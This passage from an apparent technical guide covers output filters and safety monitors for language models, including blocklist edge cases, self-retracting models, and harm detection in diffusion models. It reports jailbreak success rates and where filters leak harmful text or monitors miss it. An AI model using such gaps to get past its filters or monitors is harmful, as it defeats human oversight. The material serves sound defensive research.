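Deleting forbidden text can create other forbidden text. Suppose a company blocks the phrase "blue falcon" and also deletes mild swear words. The model writes "the blue bloody falcon", which doesn't contain the blocked phrase. The swearing filter then deletes "bloody", and the reader sees "the blue falcon".

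The blocklist therefore has to check the text as the reader will receive it, after every step that can change it. The hold-back rule described earlier would fail here if it ran on the original text, because the "b" after "blue " rules out "blue falcon" and the rule releases "blue ". If the rule runs after the deletion, the "f" of "falcon" comes directly after "blue ", so the whole phrase is still in the buffer.

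If the program deletes blocklisted phrases, one pass may not be enough. When the model writes "blue blue falcon falcon", deleting the "blue falcon" in the middle leaves another one behind, so the program has to repeat the search until it finds nothing. This always ends, because each deletion makes the text shorter. Replacing the phrase with "[removed]" prevents the two sides from joining and shows the reader that something is missing.

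Deleting a passage can change the meaning of the text around it, even if a placeholder marks the gap. For example, an answer may say, "Some people mix bleach and ammonia to clean drains. This makes a poisonous gas, so never do it." A guard that reacts to "poisonous gas" might delete the second sentence, leaving what sounds like a cleaning tip. The guard should therefore recheck the edited passage along with the request and the text on both sides. If the guard latches its verdict, so that it stays "unsafe" whatever follows, the filter must first restore the guard to its state before the deleted passage. Otherwise the guard will reject the edit even if it is safe.

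Replacement text needs the same checks, because a language model may repeat the violation in other words.

### What rewriting can enforce

Computer scientists have compared monitors that can only halt a sequence of events with monitors that can also change it. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) describe monitors that can end a running program, suppress one of its actions while letting it continue, or insert a new action. In an output filter, the actions are pieces of text.

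Inserting text lets a filter enforce rules that it can't enforce by stopping an answer, such as the earlier rule that any answer about a medicine must include a warning to consult a doctor. An edit automaton can let the answer through, wait for the model's end marker, and add the warning if the answer doesn't already include it. The reader gets a complete answer that follows the rule, without waiting for the check.

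Holding text back is also a simple kind of editing, because the filter suppresses a chunk when the model writes it and inserts the same chunk into the output once the guard approves it. An edit automaton can therefore do everything a buffer with a stop button can do, and it can also let the model continue after a deletion.

The theory usually requires that edited output always comply with the policy and that acceptable output keep its meaning. Replacing every answer with "Consult a doctor" would meet only the first requirement. Neither requirement ensures that an edited answer is useful. For example, a filter that removes three steps from a recipe may comply with its policy but leave a recipe that doesn't work.

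An edit automaton can add a missing warning late in an answer, but it can't remove text the reader has already seen, such as a card number. The rule it enforces must also be something a program can check. Looking for a standard warning is easy, but deciding whether an answer explains a scam well enough requires a trained guard, and any edit based on the guard's decision will be wrong when the guard is wrong.

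### Models that take back their own text

Researchers have also trained the generating model to detect its own violations and signal the application to delete them. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) uses a special reset token as the signal. The model might begin a violent manifesto, write the reset token and then decline. The application discards everything the model wrote before the token. The discarded text stays in the model's context while it finishes the answer, which may help it avoid repeating the mistake.

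The researchers, from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, first trained the model on examples of unsafe beginnings followed by a reset and a safe answer. They then trained it on pairs of answers, one better than the other. In some pairs, the better answer recovered from an unsafe beginning with a reset. In others, the better answer was safe throughout, while the worse one began safely, reset and then became harmful. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reset on 0.2% of the test requests after the first stage alone, compared with 49.9% after both stages.

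Llama gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of 1,033 harmful requests, compared with 5.2% after ordinary training on the same data. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the share fell from 10.8% to 6.1%. The researchers used an automated guard, Llama Guard 2, both to judge the answers and to select the training data, so the models may have partly learned to give answers that it rates as safe.

The method also helped against deliberate attacks, but some still succeeded often. When the attacker wrote the first words of Llama's answer, the success rate fell from 85% to 2.6%. Against AutoDAN, a program that writes long and persuasive attack prompts, it fell only from 84% to 37%. When a user sent each request ten times with random sampling, Llama still gave at least one unsafe answer to 16% of the requests, compared with 66% without the reset token.

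Llama reset on half of the test requests, although the version with ordinary training gave unsafe answers to only 5%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models sometimes discard acceptable text. On the test requests, resets delayed the first useful word by an average of one second and reduced useful output by about 12%. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of the delay and lost output, with little loss of safety. The models almost never reset on ordinary tasks.

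The one-second figure doesn't fully describe the delay in a streaming product. A reset can come at any point until the answer ends, so the application must either hold the whole answer or show text that it may have to erase, as Bing did. Restarting is also wasteful when the problem is small. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes pages of good code and one offensive comment.

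BSAFE replaces only the offensive part of an answer. The model writes a marker, repeats the offensive passage, writes another marker and then gives the replacement. Operators can make these corrections more or less likely for each policy, so a medical researcher could switch off a rule against medical information. The researchers tested four models on 100 answers in which an attacker had written a helpful opening and the start of a toxic passage. The models continued unsafely in 52% to 69% of cases before BSAFE training and in 6% to 9% after it. The raw output contains each offensive passage twice, so an application that mishandles the markers would make the problem worse.

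*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026), the successor to BSAFE, replaces the repetition with a token count. The model names the type of violation and writes a command to go back by, for example, 12 tokens. The application removes the last 12 tokens from a small buffer and continues with whatever the model writes next. If the command covers 50 tokens but the buffer holds only 20, the reader has already received the first 30 of those 50.

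The researchers trained the model on safe answers with harmful passages inserted, then rewarded it according to how it handled its own mistakes:

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe answer without going back | +1 |
| Broke the policy and did not go back | −1 |
| Broke the policy, went back and finished with a safe and useful answer | +1 |
| Broke the policy and went back, but the result was still unsafe or poor | −0.2 |
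| Went back over acceptable text | −0.5 |

A model receives the same reward for writing and then deleting a violation as for never writing one. This is reasonable if the application always deletes the violation before releasing the text. If the buffer is too short, the reader sees the harmful text before it is deleted, and the reward does not penalize this.

Sel and colleagues tested a model trained to use a command that removes harmful text it has already written. On a set of harmful requests from real users, the model gave unsafe answers 1% of the time. This rose to 7% when the researchers blocked the command only in the middle of an answer, and to 18% when they blocked it entirely. A model without this kind of safety training gave unsafe answers 24% of the time. The trained model had therefore learned mostly to remove harmful text and only slightly to avoid writing it. In roughly one answer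 in six, the reader was protected only if the application carried out the deletion in time.

The training did not noticeably affect scores on general knowledge, reasoning or mathematics. It also worked when a less accurate model assigned the rewards. The original reward model was about 98% accurate on the researchers' check. When they replaced it with one that was 82% accurate, unsafe answers rose only to between 2% and 4%.

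A model that corrects itself can reduce the number of answers a filter has to stop, but it shouldn't replace the filter. Whatever causes a model to write harmful text may also keep it from detecting the harm. A separate guard is more likely to catch such mistakes, and it should check the corrected text as well. Markers such as the reset token also need protection. Zhang and colleagues assume that users can't type the token or change its probability, since anyone who could suppress it could turn off the correction.

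### Refusals that become answers, and later corrections

Some answers refuse a request and then fulfil it, for example by beginning "I can't help with that, but here is how it is generally done" and continuing with a full procedure. A filter that stops checking after the refusal would miss every harmful answer of this kind. Lenin and colleagues label such answers unsafe from the point where the procedure begins. About 7% of the answers in HaloGuard 2.0's first round of training partly refused and partly complied, so the guard was trained on many examples in which an opening refusal did not mean the rest was safe.

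The reverse case is an answer that breaks the policy and then corrects itself. If the violation is still in the buffer and the application deletes it, the reader receives only acceptable text, so the filter can release the corrected answer after checking it again. If the reader has already seen the violation, the verdict should stay "unsafe" despite the correction.

A filter shouldn't always stop an answer it flags as unsafe, because the next sentence may correct a false statement the reader has already seen. Suppose a model writes that an adult can take twelve standard paracetamol tablets a day, then adds, "Sorry, the limit is eight." If the application has already released the number twelve, stopping there would leave the reader with a dangerous dose and withhold the correction. The application should let the correction through or insert one of its own. A correction doesn't help with instructions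 for making a poison, which work just as well when the next sentence tells the reader not to follow them.

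## Releasing text that is committed out of reading order

The filters described so far screen text that a model writes from left to right, so everything before the latest token is complete. That text also stays unchanged, unless the model has learned to retract its mistakes. Diffusion language models fill in text in several places at once, and some later replace words they have already filled in. A filter for such a model has to determine which text is final before it can safely release any.

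### How a masked model fills its canvas

A masked diffusion model starts with the user's request and a sequence of blank, or masked, positions. In a single pass, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at every blank. A sampler then commits the predictions that look most reliable and leaves the other positions blank. On the next pass, the model can use the committed tokens on both sides of each blank, which usually makes its predictions more certain. The process repeats until every position is filled.

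Committing several tokens in one pass saves time, but the tokens may not fit together. *SetCommit* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model's best guesses read "The plants grew because they received no water for several weeks". The model gives "plants" a probability of 95%, "water" 90%, "because" 88%, "grew" 71% and "no" 68%. A sampler that commits the four most probable words fixes "grew", even though plants without water would have died. The paper's method avoids committing uncertain neighbours together, so it commits "no" instead of "grew". On the next pass, the model predicts "died" with a probability of 99%.

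Some samplers also re-mask, blanking a committed position when new context makes its token improbable. For every token that SetCommit withdraws, it commits an extra one elsewhere. If the plan is to reduce the blanks by four and the sampler withdraws one token, it commits five. A filter that only counted blanks would not detect the withdrawal.

Many systems partly restore reading order by generating text in blocks. LLaDA, an open masked model, can finish one block of 32 positions before starting the next, though it may still commit the tokens within a block in any order.

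### The systems in use

Many of the experiments on commit order use the masked models LLaDA and Dream, which have 8 and 7 billion parameters. ByteDance and Renmin University released a third masked model, iLLaDA, in 2026, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance's "iLLaDA" is a diffusion language model that keeps up with Qwen2.5*. Inception sells diffusion models under the name Mercury. In *Introducing Mercury 2.5*, it claims a speed of 1,107 tokens a second and says that dozens of companies use the previous version in production. Mercury 3 followed in October 2026, also at more than 1,000 tokens a second, according to Constantin (2026), in *Inception's Mercury 3*.

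Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, an open model released in June 2026, starts from random tokens instead of blanks. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* says this is because an ordinary masked model cannot correct a committed word if later context shows that it was wrong. DiffusionGemma reconsiders all 256 positions on its canvas at every step.

In the procedure described in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the sampler ranks the positions by entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the model gives one token a probability of 100%. Starting with the most certain position, it accepts each one as long as the entropies of the positions ranked before it add up to no more than 0.1. If five positions have entropies of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.30, the sampler accepts the first four and rejects the fifth, because the first four add up to 0.12. Every rejected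 position gets a new random token, even if the sampler accepted that position at an earlier step.

The process ends when the average entropy is at most 0.005 and the model's best guesses have stayed the same for two steps, or after 48 steps. It takes about 12 steps on average. The model then freezes the canvas and starts on the next 256 positions. Any token on the canvas can change until the model freezes it.

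### Eight positions out of order

Suppose a masked model writes an eight-token sentence and commits the positions in the order 1, 2, 5, 6, 8, 3, 7, 4. The last column shows how many tokens a reader could see without a gap.

| Step | Position committed | Canvas | Unbroken text from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The □ □ □ □ □ □ □ | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | The blue □ □ □ □ □ □ | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | The blue □ □ past □ □ □ | 2 |
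| 4 | 6 | The blue □ □ past the □ □ | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | The blue □ □ past the □ pier | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | The blue whale □ past the □ pier | 3 |
| 7 | 7 | The blue whale □ past the old pier | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | The blue whale swam past the old pier | 8 |

After seven of the eight steps, only three tokens are readable from the left. The last step makes the other five available together.

### How DiffusionGemma orders its text

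Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, recorded which positions DiffusionGemma's sampler accepted at each call. They ran 20 prompts for each of six tasks, with five random seeds per prompt, for 600 generations in total. They counted a position as committed from the first call that accepted it.

To measure how closely this order follows reading order, they use a version of Kendall's rank correlation that allows for ties. It compares every pair of tokens in an answer. A pair is in order if the model committed the left-hand token first, reversed if it committed the right-hand token first, and tied if it committed both in the same call:

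τ<sub>b</sub> = (pairs in order − reversed pairs) / √(all pairs × untied pairs)

Writing strictly from left to right scores 1, writing from right to left scores −1, and an order unrelated to position scores about 0. The eight-token example has 28 pairs, of which 20 are in order and 8 are reversed, so its score is (20 − 8)/28, or 0.43. DiffusionGemma's writing order on code completion has the same score.

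| Task | Order correlation | Tokens committed per call | Pairs committed in the same call |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 0.51 | 25.5 | 28% |
| Completing code | 0.43 | 23.0 | 49% |
| Writing code from a description | 0.60 | 19.8 | 19% |
| Short factual answers | 0.46 | 5.8 | 50% |
| Open-ended requests | 0.50 | 12.6 | 11% |
| JSON, a data format for programs | −0.04 | 8.5 | 72% |

Pairs of tokens committed together count as ties and lower the score, so 0.51 doesn't mean that half of the tokens are out of order. The averages for maths imply that the model committed about 28% of pairs together, 58% in order and 14% in reverse. For JSON it committed 72% together and split the rest almost evenly between the two directions. This fits a format whose brackets and field names are often predictable before the contents.

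The sampler also reversed 4,524 commitments across the 600 generations, an average of 7.5 each. Only 220 generations had no reversals. Half had two or fewer, so a minority had many.

These figures probably understate how often text changes. The researchers describe DiffusionGemma as a masked model and count the times a committed position became "masked" again, but according to the technical report, such a position gets a random token instead. The report also shows that the sampler draws a new token at every step, even for positions it continues to accept. One word can therefore replace another without counting as a reversal. Such changes may be uncommon, because the model was very certain of most tokens when it first accepted them.

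The correlation is also an imperfect guide for designing a filter. A model that committed positions 2 to 8 in order and then position 1 would score 0.50, higher than the eight-token example, but a reader could see nothing until the last step. A filter designer needs to know how long the unbroken text is after each call, which Asaria and colleagues do not report.

The researchers also grouped the tokens into blocks and dated each block by its first committed token. For maths, the correlation rose from 0.59 with blocks of four tokens to 0.91 with blocks of 64. This suggests that large blocks start nearly in order, but a block that starts early can still finish late, and a filter has to wait for the block's last token to be committed.

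The study covers one model and only 20 prompts per task, and none of the tasks was about harmful text. Its code and data are available only on request. The researchers had concluded from an earlier, smaller run that the model wrote in blocks of 16 tokens, but the larger run overturned this. The evidence is enough to show that DiffusionGemma doesn't simply write from left to right, but the exact figures could change with other prompts.

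### What goes wrong in an ordinary filter

A guard trained on prefixes cannot reliably score a canvas with gaps. Suppose the canvas contains "Do □ mix bleach and ammonia". If the filter leaves out the blank, the guard receives an instruction to make a poisonous gas, although the missing word may be "not". If the filter marks the blank with a symbol, the guard receives a kind of text that was not in its training data, and its score may be unreliable.

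Gaps also make a left-to-right guard repeat some of its earlier computations. When the model fills a gap at position 4, the guard has to recompute everything from position 4 onward, including text it has already scored.

Re-masking creates a different problem because the model can replace a token after the filter has checked it. For example, the filter may approve "The blue whale", and the model may then change "whale" to another word. If the display updates to match, the reader sees a word the filter never checked, but if it keeps "whale", the reader's text differs from the model's.

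An early draft may also contain a forbidden phrase that the model would have removed on its own two steps later. A filter that treats its verdict on a draft as final would block the answer anyway, so verdicts should stay provisional until the draft is finished.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, define commitment more strictly than Asaria and colleagues, counting a token as committed at the first step after which the model never masks it again. This works well for recorded answers, but a live filter has no access to the model's later steps, so it needs a guarantee from the sampler that a token is final. Ordinary masked samplers give that guarantee as soon as they commit a token. SetCommit withdraws tokens only during a set part of the process, so a filter configured with this setting can treat committed tokens as final once that part ends. DiffusionGemma gives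 no guarantee until the canvas is finished.

### A gap after "blue"

The blocklist from earlier contains the phrase "blue falcon". At step 5 of the example, the canvas reads "The blue □ □ past the □ pier". The phrase isn't there, but the model could still write it, either with " falcon" at position 3 or with " fal" and "con" at positions 3 and 4. The verdict depends on what the model puts there:

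| Position 3 | Position 4 | "blue falcon" |
|---|---|---|
| blank | blank | possible |
| " whale" | blank | ruled out |
| " fal" | blank | possible |
| " fal" | "con" | present |
| " falcon" | blank | present |

A program can work this out by extending the tree search used for ordinary blocklists. At a blank, the program has to keep every place in the tree that some token could lead to, rather than just one. After "blue" and one blank, it may have completed the phrase, reached "blue fal" or returned to the start. Committed text after the blank then rules out some of these possibilities. The phrase is present if all the remaining possibilities contain it, and possible if only some do.

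A possible match is a poor reason to stop an answer. Before the model commits any words, the canvas could still end up containing any phrase on the blocklist, so a filter that stopped on possible matches would block every answer.

To decide what to release, the filter can apply the ordinary hold-back rule to the unbroken text and ignore everything to the right of the first gap. At step 5 the unbroken text is "The blue", so the filter releases "The " and holds "blue". At step 6 the third token turns out to be " whale", so the filter releases "blue whale". Searching across gaps is useful mainly for abandoning an answer early, when a complete forbidden phrase appears further to the right and the sampler guarantees that the phrase won't change.

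This method is safe only if the unbroken text can no longer change. If the model replaced " whale" with " falcon" at step 7, the reader would already have "The blue whale", and the finished text would contain the blocked phrase.

### When to release the text

A filter can wait for the finished canvas, release each block when it is finished, or release text as soon as it and everything before it are final. In the eight-token example, waiting for the canvas takes one check and releases everything at step 8. The third option takes four checks, at steps 1, 2, 6 and 8, but the reader gets three of the tokens before step 8.

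With two blocks of four positions, the filter would release nothing before step 8 either. The second block is complete at step 7, but the first is still missing position 4. Releasing by block saves time only if the model has to finish the blocks in order.

The table applies the rules to a masked model that fills 256 positions in 6.4 seconds, at 40 tokens a second. As before, each check takes 0.3 seconds and the guard needs 30 harmful tokens to detect harm. The last row adds the option of releasing each token as soon as the model commits it and checking afterwards.

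| Release rule | First words appear | Largest leak | Checks per canvas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished canvas | 6.7 s | 29 tokens | 1 |
| Finished block of 32, blocks in order | 1.1 s | 29 tokens | 8 |
| Final unbroken text | 0.4 to 6.7 s | 29 tokens | up to about 22 |
| Every token when committed | 0.1 s | about 53 tokens | about 22 |

These are calculations, since none of the experiments on DiffusionGemma, LLaDA or Dream described here attached an output filter to the model. The last row also assumes, optimistically, that the guard can read text with gaps and that the model never replaces a token.

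The worst possible leak is the same size under the first three rules, but leaks are more common under some than others. If the onset is equally likely to be anywhere, about one in nine harmful answers leaks with whole canvases, and about nine in ten leak with 32-token blocks. For a masked model at this speed, finished blocks are still a sensible default for most products, since few readers would accept a wait of almost seven seconds. A product that deals with seriously dangerous subjects may have to make readers wait that long.

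The choice is much easier for DiffusionGemma because its final text arrives only with the finished canvas. The block rule and the unbroken-text rule therefore have no advantage over waiting for the whole canvas. The wait is also short. The technical report gives an average of 13.56 milliseconds per step, so 12 steps take about 0.16 seconds. In that time, the model from the earlier sections, which writes 50 tokens a second, produces about eight tokens. A canvas that needed all 48 steps would take about 0.65 seconds.

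Once the canvas is finished, the filter can treat it as an ordinary chunk of 256 tokens. A left-to-right guard can read it in one pass together with the request and the earlier canvases, and the filter can also search it for blocklisted terms. If the guard flags the canvas, the application can discard it and have the model fill a new one. The earlier canvases don't need rewriting, because the model froze them before it began this one.

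Checking now takes longer than writing. DiffusionGemma takes about half a second to fill the three canvases needed for a 600-token answer. If three 0.3-second checks run one after another, the reader has the whole answer after about 1.1 seconds. Cutting each check to 0.1 seconds would reduce that to about 0.6 seconds, whereas a faster guard made little difference to the waiting time for the slower left-to-right model.

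The speed also makes it hard to justify releasing text before checking it. By the time the first check finished, the reader would already have 512 of the 600 tokens. Holding the text would delay the first words by only 0.3 seconds.

These speeds are for one request at a time on a single H100 processor. According to the technical report, left-to-right models with a standard speed-up overtake DiffusionGemma in total output at around 32 simultaneous requests. Google recommends the model mainly for local use by a few people at a time. On a busy server, each canvas would take longer to finish, so holding it would delay the reader more.

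### Checking the canvas after every call

A developer might want the guard to score the whole canvas each time the sampler commits tokens. Asaria and colleagues found that DiffusionGemma averaged between 3.3 calls for short factual answers and 17.1 for open-ended ones. The guard would therefore read about 850 to 4,400 tokens per canvas, compared with 256 if it scored only the finished canvas. A difficult answer could need more calls than its task's average, up to the limit of 48 steps, or about 12,300 tokens.

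The guard would also have to finish each check in under 14 milliseconds to keep up. SentGuard took 36 milliseconds to check a sentence, so it would fall behind after the first call. The extra checks would give almost no help in deciding when to release text, because the text isn't final until the last step. At best, they could save the computing time for the rest of a canvas, a small fraction of a second. Whether drafts contain useful early signs of harm is a separate question.

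Developers should also make sure that drafts don't reach the reader by accident. Hugging Face's *DiffusionGemma*, the documentation for a widely used software library, describes two outputs. Finished tokens go to a function called "put", and drafts go to "put_draft" if the receiving program has one. The library includes a tool that displays the drafts as they change, which is helpful in a demonstration, but a product that used it would show readers text that no filter had approved, including words missing from the final answer. Developers should connect the filter to "put" and have the product ignore the drafts.

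### Making the model keep closer to reading order

A developer can restrict where the model may commit tokens instead of adapting the filter. Yeom and colleagues tested a rule called frontier gating, which lets the sampler commit a token only at the first blank or the 15 positions after it, so the filter never has more than 15 committed tokens waiting behind a gap. In the eight-token example, a window of three positions would have let the model commit position 5 after position 2, but not yet position 6.

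The restriction improved accuracy in most of the tests. On 1,069 school maths questions, it raised the share of correct answers from 76.9% to 82.5%, and from 74.3% to 83.2% when the prompt also told the model to think step by step.

This is probably because masked models often commit the answer too early. On competition maths problems with a canvas of 512 positions, LLaDA-8B committed its final answer before at least half of the reasoning in 74% of responses. Frontier gating makes the model write more of the reasoning before the answer. The benefit for LLaDA-8B shrank as the canvas grew, from 9.3 percentage points with 256 positions to 0.4 with 1,024. Dream usually wrote its reasoning first even without gating, and it gained between 2.4 and 5.3 points.

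Yeom and colleagues used the same number of steps with and without the rule, so they did not measure its effect on speed. The rule would probably slow down a model that commits many tokens at once. DiffusionGemma commits around 20 tokens per call on several tasks. With a window of 16 tokens, it would need at least 16 calls to fill its canvas, up from an average of 12.

*Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RPD, a method that favours predictions that stay the same through the model's last layers, and reports its speed. One version fills blocks of 32 positions in order. The other works on the whole canvas and delays a token while the blanks before it are too uncertain. The table shows LLaDA's results on school maths problems.

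| Sampler | Correct answers | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA's default, in blocks | 76.5% | 10.5 |
| RPD in blocks of 32 | 75.7% | 38.6 |
| RPD on the whole canvas | 78.9% | 35.3 |

Working in blocks therefore still allowed a large gain in speed. Across two models and four test sets, the block version scored between 0.4 and 3.1 points lower than the whole-canvas version and was usually slightly faster. A developer who needs a filter may accept the lower scores, because each finished block gives the filter complete text that won't change. The whole-canvas version encourages reading order but doesn't guarantee that any particular stretch will be finished early.

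The strictest option is to generate one token at a time from left to right, which DiffusionGemma can also do. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, this reduces its speed from 1,479 to 204 tokens a second. With reasoning switched on, it scores higher in this mode on 19 of 20 benchmarks. On a set of competition maths problems, for example, it scores 84% instead of 69%. Its answers are also longer, which together with the slower speed raises the average time per benchmark answer from 2.7 to about 25 seconds.

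When DiffusionGemma writes left to right, every filter designed for prefixes works without changes, and 204 tokens a second is still faster than most people read. But if the only purpose is to make filtering easier, holding each finished canvas is better, since it solves the same problem with a delay of about 0.16 seconds. Left-to-right writing makes more sense when the developer also wants the better answers it produces.

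## Detecting harm while a diffusion model is still filling in the text

A diffusion model produces usable warning signs of harm well before its text is ready to release. At each filling step, a monitor can read the model's token probabilities and hidden states, even when the text has too many gaps for an ordinary guard model to check. After an early alarm, the system could stop generating to save computing time, or have the filter check the answer more carefully.

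The signals below come from experiments on versions of LLaDA and Dream. Some are available at the first filling step, and others only after a block or the whole process is finished.

### A prediction that the text should end

*A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) trains the generating model to predict its end-of-text token when an answer is harmful. Masked models already use this token to mark the end of an answer and to fill the unused positions after it.

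The method slightly changes the usual training for masked models, in which developers blank out words at random and the model learns to restore them. For example, "To get into hers, guess her security answers" might become "To get into hers, □ her □ answers". Because this answer is harmful, the model learns to fill both blanks with the end-of-text token. In acceptable answers, including refusals of harmful requests, it still learns to restore the original words.

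During training, the share of the answer that is blank varies from almost none to all of it, so the model is trained on every stage of filling and with blanks in every position. A high probability of the end-of-text token can therefore signal harmful text at any position, whatever order the sampler fills the blanks in.

A high probability of the end-of-text token is an imprecise alarm. The model is trained to predict that token for every blank in a harmful answer, including blanks in a harmless opening sentence, so a high probability can show that an answer is harmful without showing where the harm begins. Short, harmless answers also make the token likely, since a one-word reply leaves almost the whole canvas to fill with it.

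For this reason, the researchers' early-rejection rule looks only at the leftmost blank at the first step. If the model predicts that its answer ends there, it is probably refusing, since even a short acceptable answer would have a word in that position. With a threshold of 0.9, LLaDA-1.5 rejected the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench six times faster than without the rule, and it refused 1.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest. A threshold of 0.8 made rejection 19.3 times faster but caused somewhat more false refusals.

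The model hasn't written anything at that point, so early rejection is a check on the request. To catch answers that turn harmful later, Jeung and colleagues track the end-of-text probability through all the steps. In their example, the probability rises sharply after a compliant opening and the model stops, but they give no error rates for this later check.

The evidence for the training itself is much stronger. Across five kinds of attack, the average share of attempts that produced harmful answers fell from 60.2% to 6.8% for LLaDA and from 40.2% to 2.8% for Dream. In the hardest test, the attacker supplied a harmful answer that was complete except for one missing sentence, and the trained models almost never filled the gap with harmful text. Maths scores fell by about one or two points.

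The training's effect on false refusals is harder to judge. The trained models refused none of the XSTest requests when the early-rejection rule was off. Of 70 long requests that sound harmful but aren't, LLaDA complied with 39 before the training and 33 after, while LLaDA-1.5 complied with 32 before and 38 after. With so few requests, either change could be due to chance.

### Refusals that appear and then fade

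A model's best guess for a blank may also be an ordinary word of refusal. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) recorded when that guess was "sorry" or "can't". In the safety-trained versions of LLaDA and Dream, this happened mostly in the first 8% of filling steps and the first 2% to 8% of positions.

To separate the effect of timing from that of position, the researchers fixed a short refusal on the canvas before filling began and varied where they put it. Without the refusal, LLaDA's base version, which has no safety training, gave unsafe answers to 86% of a set of harmful requests. This fell to 8% with the refusal at the start of the answer and 42% with it three-quarters of the way through. Text fixed early can therefore influence the whole answer from almost anywhere on the canvas, though it has the most influence at the start of the answer.

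This makes the first few steps a good place to check for harm, but a refusal signal alone is a poor predictor of how the answer will end. The table shows what happened in answers to harmful requests.

| | LLaDA, unsafe answers | LLaDA, safe answers | Dream, unsafe answers | Dream, safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal signal appeared | 98% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| The model committed a refusal token | 4.1% | 98% | 2% | 100% |
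| Average duration of the signal, in steps | 7.4 | 21.3 | 4.9 | 18.8 |

Unsafe answers usually contained a refusal signal that faded before the model committed it. But the figures of 96% and 98% may be too high, because the list of refusal tokens for Dream includes ordinary words such as "really" and "information". The researchers filtered out words that were also common in harmless answers, but they took those answers from programming tasks, and such words are rare in code.

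Their defence, Refusal-Aware Early Commitment, makes the sampler commit a refusal token before the signal fades. The refusal tokens' combined probability must be above a small threshold, about 0.6% for LLaDA. The refusal tokens must also be ahead of agreeable words such as "sure" by a set margin, and at least one must be among the model's top candidates. If these conditions hold at the same position for three steps in a row, the sampler commits the most probable refusal token there.

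The method needs no training, and its benefits are moderate. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the share of unsafe answers fell from 28.8% to 23.3% for LLaDA and from 10% to 5.3% for Dream. With an attack designed for diffusion models added to the same requests, it fell from 40.5% to 34% for LLaDA and from 26.5% to 12.8% for Dream. On one of the easier sets, LLaDA did slightly worse with the method than without it.

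Wang and colleagues also found almost no loss of accuracy on school maths and news classification. Few of those questions are likely to trigger a refusal, so the results provide little evidence about false refusals on sensitive subjects. Using a fading refusal signal as an alarm would raise the same problem. The researchers compared safe and unsafe answers to harmful requests, but a brief refusal signal in an acceptable answer about, say, medicines must not set off the alarm either.

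### Risky tokens in the first block

Once the model has committed some words, a monitor can examine their hidden states. In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) compute the average hidden state for harmful requests and for harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gives a "harmful direction", and a token scores high if its hidden state points the same way.

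The researchers gave LLaDA harmful requests and tracked these scores through the first block. The scores started weak and became strong towards the end. The researchers then took the tokens that scored above a threshold for harmless text when the model committed them, and counted how many stayed above it later.

| | Still risky after 32 steps | Still risky after 96 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 80% | 72% |
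| Failed attacks | 64% | 60% |

The tokens stayed the same, but their hidden states could change as the model filled in the surrounding text. Later text often failed to make a risky token look harmless. But most risky tokens also continued to look risky in failed attacks, so this persistence alone would be a poor sign that an attack had succeeded.

The defence that Lee and colleagues built on this finding is much coarser than their measurements, because it re-masks a whole block rather than individual risky tokens. When the model finishes the first block of 32 positions, a classifier with about 4,000 weights estimates the chance of harm from the block's average hidden state. If the estimate reaches a threshold (0.12 for LLaDA-8B), the system re-masks the block and 80% of the user's request, and the model fills all these positions again.

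The system also steers the model at every step by adding a vector to the hidden states at the blanks. The vector points from harmful compliance towards refusal, and its strength depends on the harmfulness score s of the text committed so far:

strength = (s − τ) / δ, limited to the range from 0 to 1

Steering starts when the score reaches τ, and δ sets how quickly it strengthens as the score rises. For LLaDA, τ is 7. If δ were 2, a score of 8 would give half strength, and a score of 9 or more would give full strength.

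Re-masking the request removes harmful context, but it also removes most of what the user asked. In a test on Dream, re-masking the whole request instead of 60% of it reduced successful attacks from 77.9% to 26.5%, while refusals on XSTest rose only from 13.2% to 17%. But the refusal rate doesn't measure whether the new answer addresses the original question. A harmless user who triggers the classifier might get a fluent answer to a different question.

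The defence halved the average attack success rate against LLaDA-8B on HarmBench, from 50.4% to 24.9%. It was less effective against the attack designed for diffusion models, which still succeeded 64.1% of the time, down from 86.4%. Dream's average hardly changed, from 21.3% to 19.3%.

Checking early stopped more attacks than checking late. When the researchers moved the check on Dream from 25% of the way through generation to the end, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 59% to 76%. A single early check and any resulting repair added 19.5% to the computation for harmful requests, while checking after every block added 39.4%. The extra checks reduced successful attacks on LLaDA from 59.3% to 52.6%, which the researchers consider too small a gain for the added computation. Repeating the check is more useful for an output filter, because a check on the first block can't detect harm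 that begins in the second.

### Hesitation across the filling steps

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *D²-Monitor*, apply a linear probe at every filling step. The probe averages the hidden states of all positions and computes a logit, which is positive for "unsafe" and negative for "safe". A logit close to zero means that the probe is nearly undecided, and the researchers call such a step a hesitation. Suppose a model fills its canvas in eight steps, and any logit between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as hesitation:

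| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −1.2 | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Hesitation | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |

There are four hesitations. If the limit is three, the monitor passes the hidden states from steps 2 through 6 to a larger probe, which gives the verdict. If the limit is four or more, the verdict is the majority vote of the small probe's eight logits. Five of them are positive, so the verdict is "unsafe".

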